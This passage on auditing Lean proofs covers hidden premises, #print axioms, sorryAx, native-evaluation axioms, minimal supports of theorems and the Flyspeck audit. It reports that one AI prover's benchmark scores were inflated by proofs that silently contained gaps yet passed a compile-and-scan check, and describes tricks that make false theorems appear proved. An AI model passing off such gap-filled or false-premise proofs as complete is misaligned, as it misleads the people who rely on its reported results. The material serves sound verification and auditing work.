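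The third version is harder to spot. The square brackets make Lean look for an instance of `Restoring`, which would have to contain a proof of the false equation, but the theorem's own line doesn't show this. Mathlib uses the same device legitimately, for example to pass along the fact that p is prime. An author can also write `variable [Restoring]` once at the top of a file, which shortens the theorem's line to `theorem from_class : 1 = 0`. Structures can hide assumptions in a similar way. A theorem about every `SecureChannel` proves very little about security if one field of `SecureChannel` is a proof that the channel is secure.

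`#check @from_class` prints the full type, including anything that `variable` added, and the auditor can then read the definition of each class and structure in it. Applying the theorem to a concrete case also exposes the premise. Lean rejects `theorem closed : 1 = 0 := from_class` if no `Restoring` instance is in scope. Supplying one requires a proof of the equation, which is impossible without adding an axiom or using `sorry`, and either will show up in the list for `closed`.

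### How `#print axioms` works

The command looks up the theorem's type and proof term. It then looks up every constant that occurs in them, meaning every named definition, lemma or axiom, and repeats this for each constant until it finds no new ones. It lists the name of each axiom it reaches.

Lean's *Axioms* gives a short example:

```lean
theorem simpleEquality (P : Prop) : (P ∨ False) = P := or_false P
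#print axioms simpleEquality
-- 'simpleEquality' depends on axioms: [propext]
```

The word `propext` does not appear in the theorem or its proof. The command lists it because the proof uses the library lemma `or_false`, whose own proof uses `propext`. The list can therefore change even if nobody edits the theorem. If a later version of the library proved `or_false` differently, `simpleEquality` could depend on a new axiom, so a published list of axioms should state the versions of Lean and Mathlib used to produce it.

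The list does not show how the proof came to depend on an axiom. The Batteries extension library has a companion command, `#print dependents`, which lists the theorems in the file that depend on a given axiom, along with the lemmas through which they depend on it.

The five kinds of premise fare differently:

| Where the premise is | What `#print axioms` shows | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|
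| Declared axiom | The axiom's name | The axiom's statement and definitions |
| Hypothesis of the theorem | Nothing | The theorem's full type |
| Field of a structure or type class | Nothing | The definition of every structure and class in the type |
| Imported result without a Lean proof | `sorryAx`, the name of an axiom, or nothing if the result is a hypothesis | The source that the author cites |
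| Computation outside the kernel | One axiom per computation, or `Lean.trustCompiler` in older proofs | The program that ran and the code it called |

Rocq has a similar command, `Print Assumptions`. The function behind it, by Spiwack and Letouzey, collects section variables as well as axioms. A section variable is an assumption that an author declares once for part of a file, much like Lean's `variable`. Rocq lists these variables while the section is open. After the section closes, they become ordinary hypotheses of the theorem, so a Rocq auditor has to read the statement to find them, just as a Lean auditor does.

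The command also misses redefined operations, like the false ordering on the integers described earlier. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gives a two-line file that makes addition mean multiplication, proves `1 + 0 = 0`, and still passes.

The command also doesn't check proofs. Lean code can add a theorem to Lean's records without sending it through the kernel, and Lean's reference manual recommends a separate tool to catch this. Rute also objects to relying on the command because it belongs to Lean's user interface and may have bugs of its own. Niels Voss, another participant in Rute's discussion, noted that a Lean file can even change what `#print axioms` does. An auditor who has reason to distrust the author should get the list of axioms from a program that the submitted file cannot modify.

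### The three standard axioms

Most theorems that use Mathlib depend on some or all of these:

```lean
propext          : (a ↔ b) → a = b
Quot.sound       : r a b → Quot.mk r a = Quot.mk r b
Classical.choice : Nonempty α → α
```

`propext`, short for propositional extensionality, makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. Lean can then replace one with the other anywhere, as it would replace 2 + 2 with 4.

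`Quot.sound` is used to treat different objects as the same. For example, we can build the hours of a clock from the natural numbers by letting `r` relate any two numbers that differ by a multiple of 12. `Quot.mk r 1` and `Quot.mk r 13` are then the hours for 1 and 13, and the axiom makes them equal. Lean's library also uses it to prove that two functions are equal if they give the same value for every input.

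`Classical.choice` takes a proof that a type has at least one element and returns an element, without specifying which one. Lean's textbook describes this as "magically" producing data from a proposition, and calls it entirely antithetical to a computational interpretation. Together with the other two axioms, it yields the law of excluded middle, that every proposition is either true or false. Lean lists all three axioms when a user checks which ones that law depends on.

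Lean's documentation describes the three axioms as known to be consistent, and they suit ordinary mathematics. They matter if a proof is claimed to be constructive, because an existence proof that uses `Classical.choice` need not contain a method for finding the object. Even then, seeing `Classical.choice` in a proof's list of axioms is only a reason to look further. For example, the documentation has a function that returns the next odd number, with a proof that the result is odd. Lean can run the function, but its list contains all three axioms because the automatically generated proof uses them. A different proof of the same fact might need fewer axioms.

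### `sorryAx` and the scores of three provers

When an author writes `sorry`, Lean fills the gap with the axiom `sorryAx`, which can prove any proposition. Lean also does this for some proofs that fail with an error. If `sorryAx` appears in a theorem's list of axioms, the theorem or something it depends on is unfinished.

Searching the file for the word `sorry` is a poor substitute for the axiom list that `#print axioms` produces, because an unfinished lemma may be in another file. In that case the editor still puts its double blue tick beside the theorem, because the theorem's own proof is complete. However, the axiom list shows `sorryAx` only once, however many gaps there are, and doesn't show what is missing.

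A tactic can also produce a `sorry` that nobody typed. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Bodla and Yang (2026) tested three AI provers on two collections of mathematics problems and two of physics problems. They compared having each prover write complete proofs independently with using it in a search that tried different plans and favoured those that led to proofs that compiled. A proof counted as successful if Lean compiled it and a scan found no `sorry`.

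They then added `#print axioms` to every proof that had passed, from every prover, and compiled it again. Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B had no proofs that depended on `sorryAx`. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B did, but only on PutnamBench, a collection of 659 problems in the style of university competitions:

| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on PutnamBench | Problems solved before the audit | After the audit |
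|---|---|---|
| Complete proofs, 32 attempts per problem | 13 | 9 |
| Complete proofs, 128 attempts | 18 | 10 |
| Search, 32 attempts | 27 | 16 |
| Search, 128 attempts | 44 | 25 |

DeepSeek's developers had already described the cause in Lean 4.9.0. Their prover used `apply?`, a tactic meant for interactive use that searches the library for a useful lemma. In certain circumstances, `apply?` left a gap in the proof without the warning it should have given, and the proof compiled. Bodla and Yang could still reproduce this in version 4.15.0.

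The audit also reversed the ranking of the two provers. With search, DeepSeek's prover had appeared to beat Goedel's by 27 problems to 26 with 32 attempts, and by 44 to 36 with 128. After the audit, it trailed by 16 to 26 and by 25 to 36. Extra attempts helped less, too. Generating 128 complete proofs instead of 32 had seemed to solve five more problems, but the audit reduced that gain to one.

Search produced more of the bad proofs than independent sampling did. Bodla and Yang decline to attribute the difference to search, and each PutnamBench figure comes from a single run, though one might expect such a difference because search rewards whatever compiles. They found no such proofs on miniF2F, an easier collection, which agrees with ProofGate's result for a DeepSeek prover there.

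Bodla and Yang's counts of bad proofs may be too low. In a discussion that Wieser (2025) started in May, Thomas Zhu pointed out that the function Lean uses to collect axioms was unreliable and had returned an empty list in one example. Bodla and Yang used a version of Lean from before that discovery.

### Axioms that an author adds

Any other name in the list refers to an axiom somebody declared, unless it comes from native evaluation (see below). The proof then depends on that axiom being true, so the auditor has to read the axiom as carefully as the theorem.

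A reasonable principle may contradict the standard three axioms, so judging an axiom on its own is not always enough. Lean's documentation illustrates this with a principle that holds in some programming languages. Suppose a function f works on lists of every type, and g converts single items from one type to another. The principle is that converting each item and then applying f gives the same result as applying f and then converting each item. This seems plausible because the behavior of a function that works for every type should not depend on what the items are. Reversing a list, for example, obeys the principle.

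In Lean, however, excluded middle makes it possible to define a function f that returns the empty list if the items are natural numbers and otherwise returns the list unchanged. Take a list with one item that is not a number, and let g turn that item into 42. Applying g first gives [42], and f then returns the empty list. Applying f first leaves the list unchanged, and g then turns it into [42]. The principle implies that these two results are equal, so anyone who adds the principle to Lean as an axiom can prove anything.

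A more common reason for declaring an axiom is to use a published theorem without formalising its proof. The Morgan–Mullen conjecture, from 1996, is about finite fields, which are finite number systems with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It predicts that whenever a field of q elements lies inside a larger one of qⁿ elements, the larger field contains an element with two properties. The powers of this element run through every non-zero element of the larger field, and its conjugates, certain elements related to it by symmetry, form a basis over every field in between.

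Hellwig (2026), in *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture*, proves the case n > q with arguments that AI models generated under his direction, and AI also wrote the entire Lean formalisation. The main Lean theorem covers every n, and depends on four axioms besides the standard three. Two of them record Lean's trust in compiled code. The other two are cited results:

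- `garefalakis_kapetanakis` is the case n ≤ q, which Garefalakis and Kapetanakis proved earlier.
- `rosser_schoenfeld_psi` is an inequality by Rosser and Schoenfeld. It bounds the logarithm of the least common multiple of 1, 2, …, ⌊x⌋ by 1.03883x, for x > 0.

Declaring the two axioms by name is much better than leaving `sorry`s, because a reader can see what the proof assumes and look up the original results. The Lean versions may still not match them. A proved theorem can safely be stronger than the claim, but an axiom that is stronger than its source may be false. If the second axiom left out the condition x > 0, it would also apply to x = 0. The least common multiple of no numbers is 1, whose logarithm is 0, so the axiom would assert 0 < 0, and Lean could then prove any statement, including the negation of the conjecture. Hellwig checked both axioms against the published results, as well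 as the main theorem and its definitions, but did not review the rest of the Lean code.

Accepting a published theorem also means accepting whatever its own proof relied on, which the list cannot show. The proof by Garefalakis and Kapetanakis includes a computer calculation that left 37 pairs of q and n unsettled. An older theorem settles 24 of them, and examples that Morgan and Mullen found by computer settle the other 13. Anyone auditing a proof of the full conjecture has to decide whether to trust the calculation, the older theorem and the examples.

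Other theorems in the same project need fewer axioms. Hellwig's lower bound for the number of completely normal elements, those with the second property, does not use `garefalakis_kapetanakis`. One of his inequalities about the elements with both properties needs only the three standard axioms. A statement such as "the project uses four extra axioms" therefore does not describe every theorem in it, and the auditor should run the command on the cited theorem.

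### Computations outside the kernel

Some proofs are largely calculation, such as checking a theorem for each of finitely many cases. Lean's `decide` tactic does this by unfolding definitions step by step. The kernel repeats the work, so nobody has to trust the program that did it, but this is slow. The `native_decide` tactic compiles the test to machine code and accepts the answer, which is called native evaluation. It can quickly finish calculations that are impractical with `decide`.

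The calculation's answer is a premise, because no derivation backs it up. Until 2026 Lean recorded it with two general axioms, `Lean.ofReduceBool` and `Lean.trustCompiler`. The proof term contained a request to run the calculation, and the kernel called the compiler when it reached that point. The statement of `Lean.trustCompiler` is just `True`, so it has no mathematical content. It exists so that `#print axioms` has something to list.

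Lean 4.29 changed this. As Breitner (2026), in *Heads up*, explained before the change, the tactic now runs the calculation itself. If the result is `true`, the tactic declares a new axiom asserting that this particular calculation equals `true`. His example uses `bv_decide`, a tactic for facts about fixed-width binary numbers. This was its list before and after:

```text
[propext, Classical.choice, Lean.ofReduceBool, Lean.trustCompiler, Quot.sound]
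[propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound, bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5]
```

The new name identifies the theorem and tactic that created the axiom. In the editor, an auditor can click the name to jump to the right line. The auditor can also read which calculation Lean accepted without proof. Under the old system, one pair of axioms covered every calculation in the proof and any others that someone might add.

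An independent checker cannot confirm either kind. It has no access to Lean's compiler, so it cannot run the calculation as Lean did, and repeating the calculation step by step would bring back the slowness the author wanted to avoid. It can still verify everything else in a proof of the new kind by treating each calculation as an axiom. Hellwig notes that external checkers such as Lean4Lean get stuck on the old kind because they don't implement the request to compute.

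The premise also covers more than the words "trust the compiler" suggest. Many Lean functions have both a logical definition, which the kernel uses in proofs, and a faster replacement, which compiled programs use. The replacement is often written in C or C++, and the programmer attaches it with a label such as `implemented_by` or `extern`. If the two versions disagree, native evaluation can produce a result that is false under the logical definition. Carneiro (2025), in *ofReduceBool and all that*, complained that the old axiom meant trusting "an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler", and was nearly useless except as something to check for and reject. The new axioms address part of his complaint by showing which result the proof assumed, but they don't show which replacements ran to produce it.

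According to Lean's manual, native evaluation is generally trustworthy when used through specific tactics such as `bv_decide`, because the extra code they rely on is fixed and vetted. Direct use of `native_decide` is riskier, since it can run any code the author supplies. This distinction is sensible for honest authors, but when an AI system has written the file, the auditor should also look for new replacements in the file itself.

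In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits showed that a function's compiled code can disagree with its logical definition. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a low-level text function in Lean whose two versions gave different answers for an extreme input. The company used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's last theorem in a few lines, and Lean's editor showed its usual blue ticks. The kernel reasoned correctly, but from a false premise, which `#print axioms` listed as a native-evaluation axiom. The fault affected stable versions up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers corrected it in the first release candidate for 4.34.0.

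The danger is different for a proof that needs native evaluation for honest reasons. Guo, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact rational certificates and a Lean formalization of the eleven-variable Vasc inequality*, used AI tools to prove that a certain sum of eleven fractions is never negative. For positive numbers x₀, …, x₁₀ arranged in a circle, the sum adds up

> (xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁) / (xᵢ₊₁ + xᵢ₊₂)

for every i, with x₁₁ meaning x₀ and x₁₂ meaning x₁. Their method reduces this to two facts about polynomials and then to a very large but finite calculation, with 606 matrices to test and more than 40,000 pairs of coefficients to compare. The final Lean theorem has one hypothesis, that the numbers are positive. Its list contains the three standard axioms and 1,215 native-evaluation axioms, with no `sorryAx` and no other additions.

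An auditor will learn more from what the 1,215 axioms have in common than from reading them one by one. They all assert the results of finite checks on integers and polynomials. Ordinary Lean proofs, which the kernel has checked, show that passing these checks implies the inequality, so the remaining doubt is whether the compiled code calculated correctly. Two Python programs from Guo and colleagues provide some outside evidence that it did. They verify the same matrices and coefficients with exact arithmetic, in under ten seconds altogether. They don't run through Lean's compiler, so a bug there would be unlikely to affect them in the same way. They don't prove the axioms, though, because the axioms are about the Lean functions and the Python programs are separate code.

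The project uses Lean 4.29.0, which contains the fault that Trail of Bits found. The fault is in a text-handling function, so it is unlikely to cause errors in integer calculations, but rerunning the project on a corrected version would be a reasonable precaution. A complete rebuild is worth doing anyway, because although the team built the project successfully, they took the published list of axioms from files compiled earlier and had not done a fresh build of the version they released.

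Hellwig's formalisation also relies on native evaluation, for 25 checking programs. A separate audit file lists them and confirms that none of the project's own functions that they call has a replacement attached, but readers must still trust the replacements in Lean's libraries. The project runs on Lean 4.34.1 but directly calls the older mechanism, which still works but which Lean's developers plan to remove. All 25 calculations therefore appear in his list as the same two axioms, while those of Guo and colleagues take up 1,215 entries. Much of that difference comes from how each project records its calculations, so the number of axioms is a poor guide to how much readers must take on trust.

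## Can two proofs of one theorem rest on different premises?

`#print axioms` reports on one proof. Another proof of the same theorem may use other premises, so an auditor who finds a bad axiom in the list has found a bad proof but does not yet know whether the theorem has a better one. Here is the smallest case worth looking at, with four premises and two proofs of q:

```lean
opaque p : Prop
opaque q : Prop
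opaque r : Prop

axiom A : p
axiom B : p → q
axiom C : r
axiom D : r → q

theorem viaP : q := B A
theorem viaR : q := D C

#print axioms viaP
-- 'viaP' depends on axioms: [A, B]
#print axioms viaR
-- 'viaR' depends on axioms: [C, D]
```

`opaque` introduces a proposition without giving Lean any information about its content. The two theorems have the same statement, but their axiom lists don't overlap.

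A support for a theorem is a set of premises that suffices to derive it. A support is minimal if the theorem can't be derived after removing any one of its premises. Here q has exactly two minimal supports, {A, B} and {C, D}. The set {A, B, C} is also a support, but it isn't minimal, because q follows from A and B alone.

Suppose the auditor doubts A and withdraws it. The first proof then fails, but the second still establishes the theorem because it does not use A. In general, a theorem remains provable after losing a premise if and only if some support avoids that premise. Such a support still proves the theorem. Conversely, if the theorem follows from the remaining premises, those used in its proof form such a support. The same rule applies to losing several premises at once. Without A and C, for example, q has no proof left, because no support avoids both.

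The second proof rests on C and D, so it is unaffected whether A is unproved or false. Even if A is false, that does not undermine C or D.

### How much a second proof adds

Suppose each premise has a 90 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others. For A and B to be independent, B must mean more than "p is false or q is true", because that claim and A can't both be false. B could be a cited general theorem that implies p → q, and D could be read the same way.

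Both premises of the first proof are then true with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Each proof has a 0.19 chance of having at least one false premise, and both do with probability 0.19², or about 0.036. So at least one of the two proofs has only true premises with probability 1 − 0.19² ≈ 0.964.

The gain is much smaller if the proofs share a premise. With the supports {A, B} and {A, C}, A has to be true along with at least one of B and C, which has probability 0.9 × (1 − 0.1²) = 0.891. Adding more proofs that all use A cannot raise this above 0.9.

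All of these figures are lower bounds on the probability that q is true. Even if an argument for q contains a mistake, q may still be true for reasons that none of the four premises covers.

The calculation also depends heavily on the independence assumption. Without it, the 90 per cent figures guarantee a probability of only 0.8 for one proof and no more for two, because the premises of both might fail in exactly the same circumstances. That is a realistic worry when one AI model has written both proofs and taken its premises from the same literature.

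### Keeping a record of supports

Since the 1980s, truth maintenance systems have worked alongside programs that draw inferences, recording what each conclusion rests on. Earlier systems kept one consistent set of beliefs at a time and had to revise it whenever an assumption changed. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes a system that can consider many sets of assumptions at once. One of its uses was finding faults in electronic circuits, where the assumptions are that each component works and a surprising measurement shows that at least one doesn't.

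The system labels every conclusion with the minimal consistent sets of assumptions from which it follows. Provan (1988), in *The Computational Complexity of Assumption-Based Truth Maintenance Systems*, describes a label as a set of minimal supports. The label of q would be {A, B}, {C, D}. To find out whether q still follows without A, the system looks for a set in the label that doesn't contain A, without redoing any proofs.

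One of de Kleer's examples shows how the system computes a label. There are five assumptions, A to E, unrelated to the four above, and the system already knows that A, B and E contradict one another. It has these two labels:

| Conclusion | Minimal supports |
|---|---|
| x + y = 1 | {A, B} and {B, C, D} |
| x = 1 | {A, C} and {D, E} |

The two conclusions together imply y = 0. The system combines each support in one row with each support in the other, which gives {A, B, C}, {A, B, D, E}, {A, B, C, D} and {B, C, D, E}. It discards {A, B, C, D} because {A, B, C} is already enough, and {A, B, D, E} because it contains the contradictory trio. The label for y = 0 is therefore {A, B, C} and {B, C, D, E}. Both supports contain B and C, so losing either premise would destroy both supports, while losing only one of A, D or E would leave one intact.

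A label is complete only for the inferences the system has received. The system treats each conclusion as an indivisible symbol and does not look for proofs itself. If nobody had reported the step from C and D to q, the label of q would contain only {A, B}, and q would appear to depend on A. Similarly, an auditor who has one Lean proof and its axiom list cannot tell from them alone whether another proof avoids one of those axioms.

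### Finding a minimal support

If nobody has recorded the supports, the simplest way to find a minimal one is deletion. The search goes through the premises one at a time and discards each one that the others can do without:

1. Start with A, B, C and D.
2. Try without A. The other three still prove q, so discard A.
3. Try without B. C and D still prove q, so discard B.
4. Try without C. D alone does not prove q, so keep C.
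5. Try without D. C alone does not prove q, so keep D.

The search returns {C, D}. If it had tried C and D first, it would have returned {A, B}.

One pass is enough to guarantee a minimal set of premises. Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen (2016) prove this for models of hardware and software in *Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties*. If the search kept a premise X, then the other premises remaining at that point could not prove q without it. The search may have discarded more premises afterwards, but removing premises cannot make q provable. So the final set cannot prove q without X either.

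However, the result need not be the smallest support. Suppose someone adds q itself as a fifth premise, E. The smallest support is now {E}, but a search that tests E first will discard it and return one of the pairs. That is a better result for the auditor, because a proof that assumes its own conclusion is worthless. A contradictory premise is just as bad. The false equation (n − 1) + 1 = n for natural numbers can prove any theorem in Lean, so a search for small supports may well return it alone. De Kleer's system avoids this by excluding contradictory sets from its labels.

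For propositional logic, where statements are built only from letters and words like "and", "not" and "implies", a program called a SAT solver can carry out each test. It decides whether a collection of statements can all be true together. Premises prove q exactly when they cannot all be true together with "not q", so a search for supports becomes a search for small impossible collections. A minimal unsatisfiable subset is a collection that cannot all be true, although removing any one member would make it possible. The four premises and "not q" contain two such subsets:

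> {A, B, not q} and {C, D, not q}

Removing "not q" from each subset leaves the two minimal supports. If a search returns a subset that does not contain "not q", the premises contradict one another on their own, which is a more serious problem than a redundant axiom.

Listing every minimal support can be impractical because there may be exponentially many. Suppose a theorem needs ten lemmas and each lemma follows from either of two premises. Then 20 premises give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal supports, and 40 premises arranged the same way give more than a million. De Kleer thought his system was practical even with a thousand assumptions, arguing that problems that force it to consider every combination are hard to construct.

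Deletion has a more basic problem outside propositional logic. Each test requires deciding whether some premises prove the theorem, and no program can always decide that in a logic as expressive as Lean's. If a prover runs all night without deriving q from the premises other than A, there may be no such proof, or the prover may be too weak to find it. Keeping A is safe because the premises are then still a support, but nobody has shown that the support is minimal or that the theorem needs A.

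Showing that a theorem needs a particular premise takes positive evidence. This can be a case where the other premises are true and the theorem is false. For instance, D alone does not prove q, because D is true when r and q are both false. It can also be a proof that the theorem implies the premise.

### Cores of a design

Engineers face the same problem when they verify designs with a model checker, a program that automatically proves that a system can never enter a bad state. The design is a list of equations, which serve as the premises. Ghassabani and colleagues use the term "inductive validity core" for a set of equations that suffices to prove a property.

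The first example is a small filter. At each step it combines its input with its previous output using some function f, takes the absolute value of the result, and adds that to a running total. The property to prove is that the total never becomes negative. This is true whatever f does, because the filter only adds absolute values, so the minimal core leaves out the equation containing f. Tracing which variables feed into which would not show that this equation is unnecessary, because the total depends on f even though its sign does not.

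A surprisingly small core can also be a warning. If a property holds without large parts of the design, the engineers may have built the model wrongly or stated a weaker property than they intended. Auditors of mathematical theorems can likewise treat it as a warning when a proof does not use a hypothesis that ought to matter.

Deletion was too slow for the larger designs, and on 19 of 476 designs it had not finished after an hour. Ghassabani and colleagues therefore developed a faster method that starts from an existing proof and removes what that proof doesn't need. Its cores were on average about 21 per cent larger than the minimal ones found by continuing with deletion, and in the worst case more than eight times as large. This is partly because the method considers only the lemmas in the proof it starts from, and a smaller core may require others. A list of axioms has the same limitation,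 because it also comes from a single proof.

Ghassabani, Whalen and Gacek look for every minimal core in a later paper, *Efficient Generation of All Minimal Inductive Validity Cores*. Their example is an aircraft device that switches on when either of two altimeters reads below a threshold. The property to prove is that it switches on when both do. Because one low reading is enough, a proof needs only one altimeter, so there are two minimal cores of four equations each. They share three equations and differ only in which altimeter they use.

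The model's eight equations form 256 possible sets, but the search tests only six. When a set fails to prove the property, the search rules out all its subsets, and when it finds a core, it rules out every larger set that contains it. Ghassabani and colleagues then sort the equations into those that every minimal core contains and those that only some contain. An engineer can change an equation in the second group and still rely on a proof that doesn't use it.

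They ran the search on 475 designs, and 394 had only one minimal core. For 12 of the others, it found a smaller core than deletion had, in one case five equations instead of 30. Many properties of real designs therefore allow little choice of premises, but a single deletion run cannot show which ones. When a test ran out of time, as happened for 15 designs, the program treated the set as inadequate and attached a warning that the answer might be approximate. Anyone who reports a minimal set of axioms for a Lean theorem should give a similar warning if an axiom was kept only because a prover failed without it.

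### What a mathematical theorem needs

An axiom list can show that a theorem does not need an axiom, since a proof without it exists. It cannot show that the theorem does need one. Sometimes even the proof itself doesn't need an axiom in its list:

```lean
theorem detour (s : Prop) (h : s) : s := by
  have unused : s ∨ ¬s := Classical.em s
  exact h

#print axioms detour
-- 'detour' depends on axioms: [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
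```

The second line proves an instance of excluded middle that nothing uses. It still remains in the proof term and brings in all three standard axioms. Without that line, the axiom list would be empty. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, looked for such unused claims in 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics. In the median project, 0.9 per cent of the intermediate claims went unused. The figure was 1.0 per cent for human research projects and zero for Mathlib, whose reviewers tidy proofs before accepting them. Unused claims are therefore rare, and about as common in machine-written proofs as in those by people working towards a particular result, but a single one can add an axiom to the list.

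Mathematicians do have ways to prove that an axiom is necessary. The axiom of choice provides the best-known example. It says that, given any collection of non-empty sets, however large, one can pick an element from each. The usual proof that every vector space has a basis relies on it. (A basis is a set of vectors from which one can build every vector in the space in exactly one way, by adding finitely many multiples.)

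In 1984 Andreas Blass proved the converse, that in ZF (the usual axioms of set theory without choice) the statement "every vector space has a basis" implies the axiom of choice. If ZF is consistent, it cannot prove choice, so it cannot prove that statement either. Any addition to ZF that makes the statement provable must also make choice provable, even if it goes by another name, such as Zorn's lemma.

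Blass's theorem is about all vector spaces at once. For ordinary three-dimensional space, anyone can write down a basis of three arrows of length one at right angles. But if a Lean author proves that this space has a basis by citing the general theorem that every vector space has one, `Classical.choice` will appear in the list of axioms, and only a second proof without it will show that it was avoidable.

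If an arithmetical statement can be proved in ZFC, which is ZF set theory plus the axiom of choice, it can also be proved in ZF alone. Arithmetical statements are statements about the natural numbers that use only addition, multiplication, logical words, and phrases such as "for every number" and "there is a number". Fermat's last theorem is one, and the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to one.

The argument goes back to Kurt Gödel's work in the late 1930s. He showed that any universe of sets satisfying ZF contains a smaller universe, the constructible sets, that satisfies both ZF and choice. The conclusion of a ZFC proof is therefore true in the smaller universe. Both universes have the same natural numbers with the same addition and multiplication, so an arithmetical conclusion is also true in the larger one.

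This result compares ZFC with ZF, and Lean uses neither, so it does not justify disregarding `Classical.choice` whenever a Lean theorem about whole numbers lists it. When set theorists give up choice, they keep excluded middle, which belongs to their logic. Lean derives excluded middle from `Classical.choice`, so giving up that axiom means losing excluded middle too. For example, "every computer program either halts or runs forever" is an arithmetical statement that ZF proves immediately by excluded middle. Without `Classical.choice`, Lean's standard axioms do not supply that step.

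Lean's logic also contains an infinite hierarchy of universes, which are types whose members are types. This makes Lean with its standard axioms strong enough to prove that ZFC is consistent. That is also an arithmetical statement, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ZFC cannot prove it unless ZFC is inconsistent. So a Lean theorem whose axiom list contains only the standard three may still be unprovable in ZFC, and the list doesn't show this because universes are not axioms. A similar elimination of choice may well be possible in Lean if excluded middle is added back as a separate axiom, but someone would have to prove it.

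### Reverse mathematics

Blass assumed the theorem and derived the axiom. Reverse mathematics, which Harvey Friedman began in the 1970s, does this systematically. A logician fixes a weak base theory, adds the theorem as an axiom, and tries to derive the principle that the theorem's usual proof relies on. If the derivation succeeds, and the base theory cannot prove the principle alone, the theorem needs that principle or something at least as strong.

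The most common base theory, RCA₀, covers roughly the mathematics that one can do with computable constructions. Two theorems from a first course in analysis turn out to need different additions to it:

- The Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem says that every bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence. Over RCA₀ it is equivalent to arithmetical comprehension, which says that every arithmetical formula defines a set of numbers.
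- The Heine–Borel theorem says that if a sequence of open intervals covers all the numbers from 0 to 1, then finitely many of them already do. It is equivalent to a weaker principle called weak Kőnig's lemma. This says that if an infinite tree splits at most two ways at each point, it contains an infinite path.

These results are informative only if the base theory is weak. Lean with Mathlib can prove both theorems and both principles, so all four imply one another there, just as "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational" do. To do reverse mathematics in Lean, one has to define the weak theory inside Lean and prove theorems about what it can derive.

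An auditor can sometimes show in one line that every proof of a theorem must include the content of a particular premise. Hellwig's Lean proof of the Morgan–Mullen conjecture assumes the case n ≤ q as an axiom, citing Garefalakis and Kapetanakis. Any proof of the whole conjecture also proves that case, although a later one could derive it in Lean instead of assuming it. His other cited axiom, the Rosser–Schoenfeld inequality, is used to estimate sizes, and a different estimate might work equally well. An error in the source for the inequality might therefore be avoided by using another estimate, while an error in the source for the case n ≤ q would leave a case that any complete proof still has to establish.

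### Equal proofs with different axiom lists

Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, a rule known as proof irrelevance. It applies even to the two proofs of q, which have no premise in common:

```lean
theorem same : viaP = viaR := rfl

#print axioms same
-- 'same' depends on axioms: [A, B, C, D]
```

`rfl` proves that two things are equal because they agree by definition. The kernel checks that both sides prove q and accepts the equation without comparing the proofs themselves. The new theorem's list contains all four premises because its statement mentions both proofs.

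Proof irrelevance is useful in ordinary mathematics. Lean can represent a prime number as a pair of a number and a proof that the number is prime. Without proof irrelevance, 7 with one proof and 7 with another might count as two different primes.

Since `viaP` and `viaR` are equal, any property stated in Lean that holds of one also holds of the other, so no Lean theorem can express that one uses A and the other does not. `#print axioms` can tell them apart only because it is a program that reads the stored terms from outside the logic.

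A library developer can therefore replace the proof `B A` with `D C` under the same name, and later files that use the theorem will normally still compile. Those files' axiom lists may change without an error message, which is another reason for a published list to state the version of the code it describes.

### Is any accepted proof as good as any other?

One might object that a difference in premises doesn't matter once the kernel has accepted a proof. The theorem is then established, a second proof cannot establish it further, and the two proofs are equal in Lean.

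The objection is right about the truth of the theorem if the auditor is certain of every premise in both proofs. An auditor who has no doubts about the other two standard axioms has no more reason to trust an ordinary theorem because it has a proof from `propext` alone, though someone who wants a method of calculation may still prefer one proof to the other. But the kernel's acceptance of a proof does not make its premises certain, so two accepted proofs are equally good only if their premises are equally good.

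The difference matters when a premise fails. Suppose one author proves a numerical fact with `native_decide` and another proves it with the slower `decide`. After Trail of Bits published its contradiction from native evaluation, anyone relying on the first proof had to ask whether the fault affected it, while the second proof did not use native evaluation. If the calculation is small enough, an auditor can remove the doubt by asking for the slower proof, which leaves the theorem unchanged.

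A second proof is also easy to overrate, because two Lean proofs of one formal statement share that statement, its definitions and usually the kernel that checked them. Let K be the premise that the kernel worked correctly and that the formal statement means what the English claim means. The supports for the English claim are then {A, B, K} and {C, D, K}. If each premise is 90 per cent likely and independent of the others, the probability that at least one support holds in full is 0.729 with one proof and 0.868 with both. More Lean proofs of the same statement cannot raise this probability above 0.9, because they all depend on K. To raise it further, the auditor has to make K more certain by reading the definitions and checking the proof with a different program.

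## How should a proof from an untrusted source be checked?

Auditors faced this question before AI systems wrote formal proofs. In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement packs equal spheres more densely than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. The proof had about 300 pages of text and relied on some 40,000 lines of code. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024), Hales recalls that twelve referees worked on it for years until they "became exhausted and quit". Mark Adams (2016), in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics*, reports that they had found no error but would say only that they were 99 per cent certain of the proof. In 2003 Hales started Flyspeck, a project to write a formal proof, which finished in 2014 after about 20 person-years of work.

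Much of the formal proof came from outside contributors. Hales split the main text into about 700 lemmas, offered cash for each, and accepted any script that proved the agreed statement without adding axioms. Adams thought an auditor should assume malicious intent rather than argue that an innocent mistake was unlikely to do harm. An auditor of AI-written proofs is in much the same position.

### The Flyspeck audit

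Adams showed that reading the scripts would not have been enough. He took a lemma from Flyspeck, made it false by changing an exponent from 2 to 4, and got the proof assistant HOL Light to accept it. He then printed the altered proof and invited readers to find the trick. The proof used a helper function named `eval`, already part of the project, which could turn an arbitrary value into a "theorem" without involving the kernel. The same name occurs more than 30 times elsewhere in the scripts with unrelated meanings, so even an auditor who knew about the function could have missed this use.

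Adams checked the main text of the proof in four steps:

1. He ran the original scripts in HOL Light, which took about 3.5 hours.
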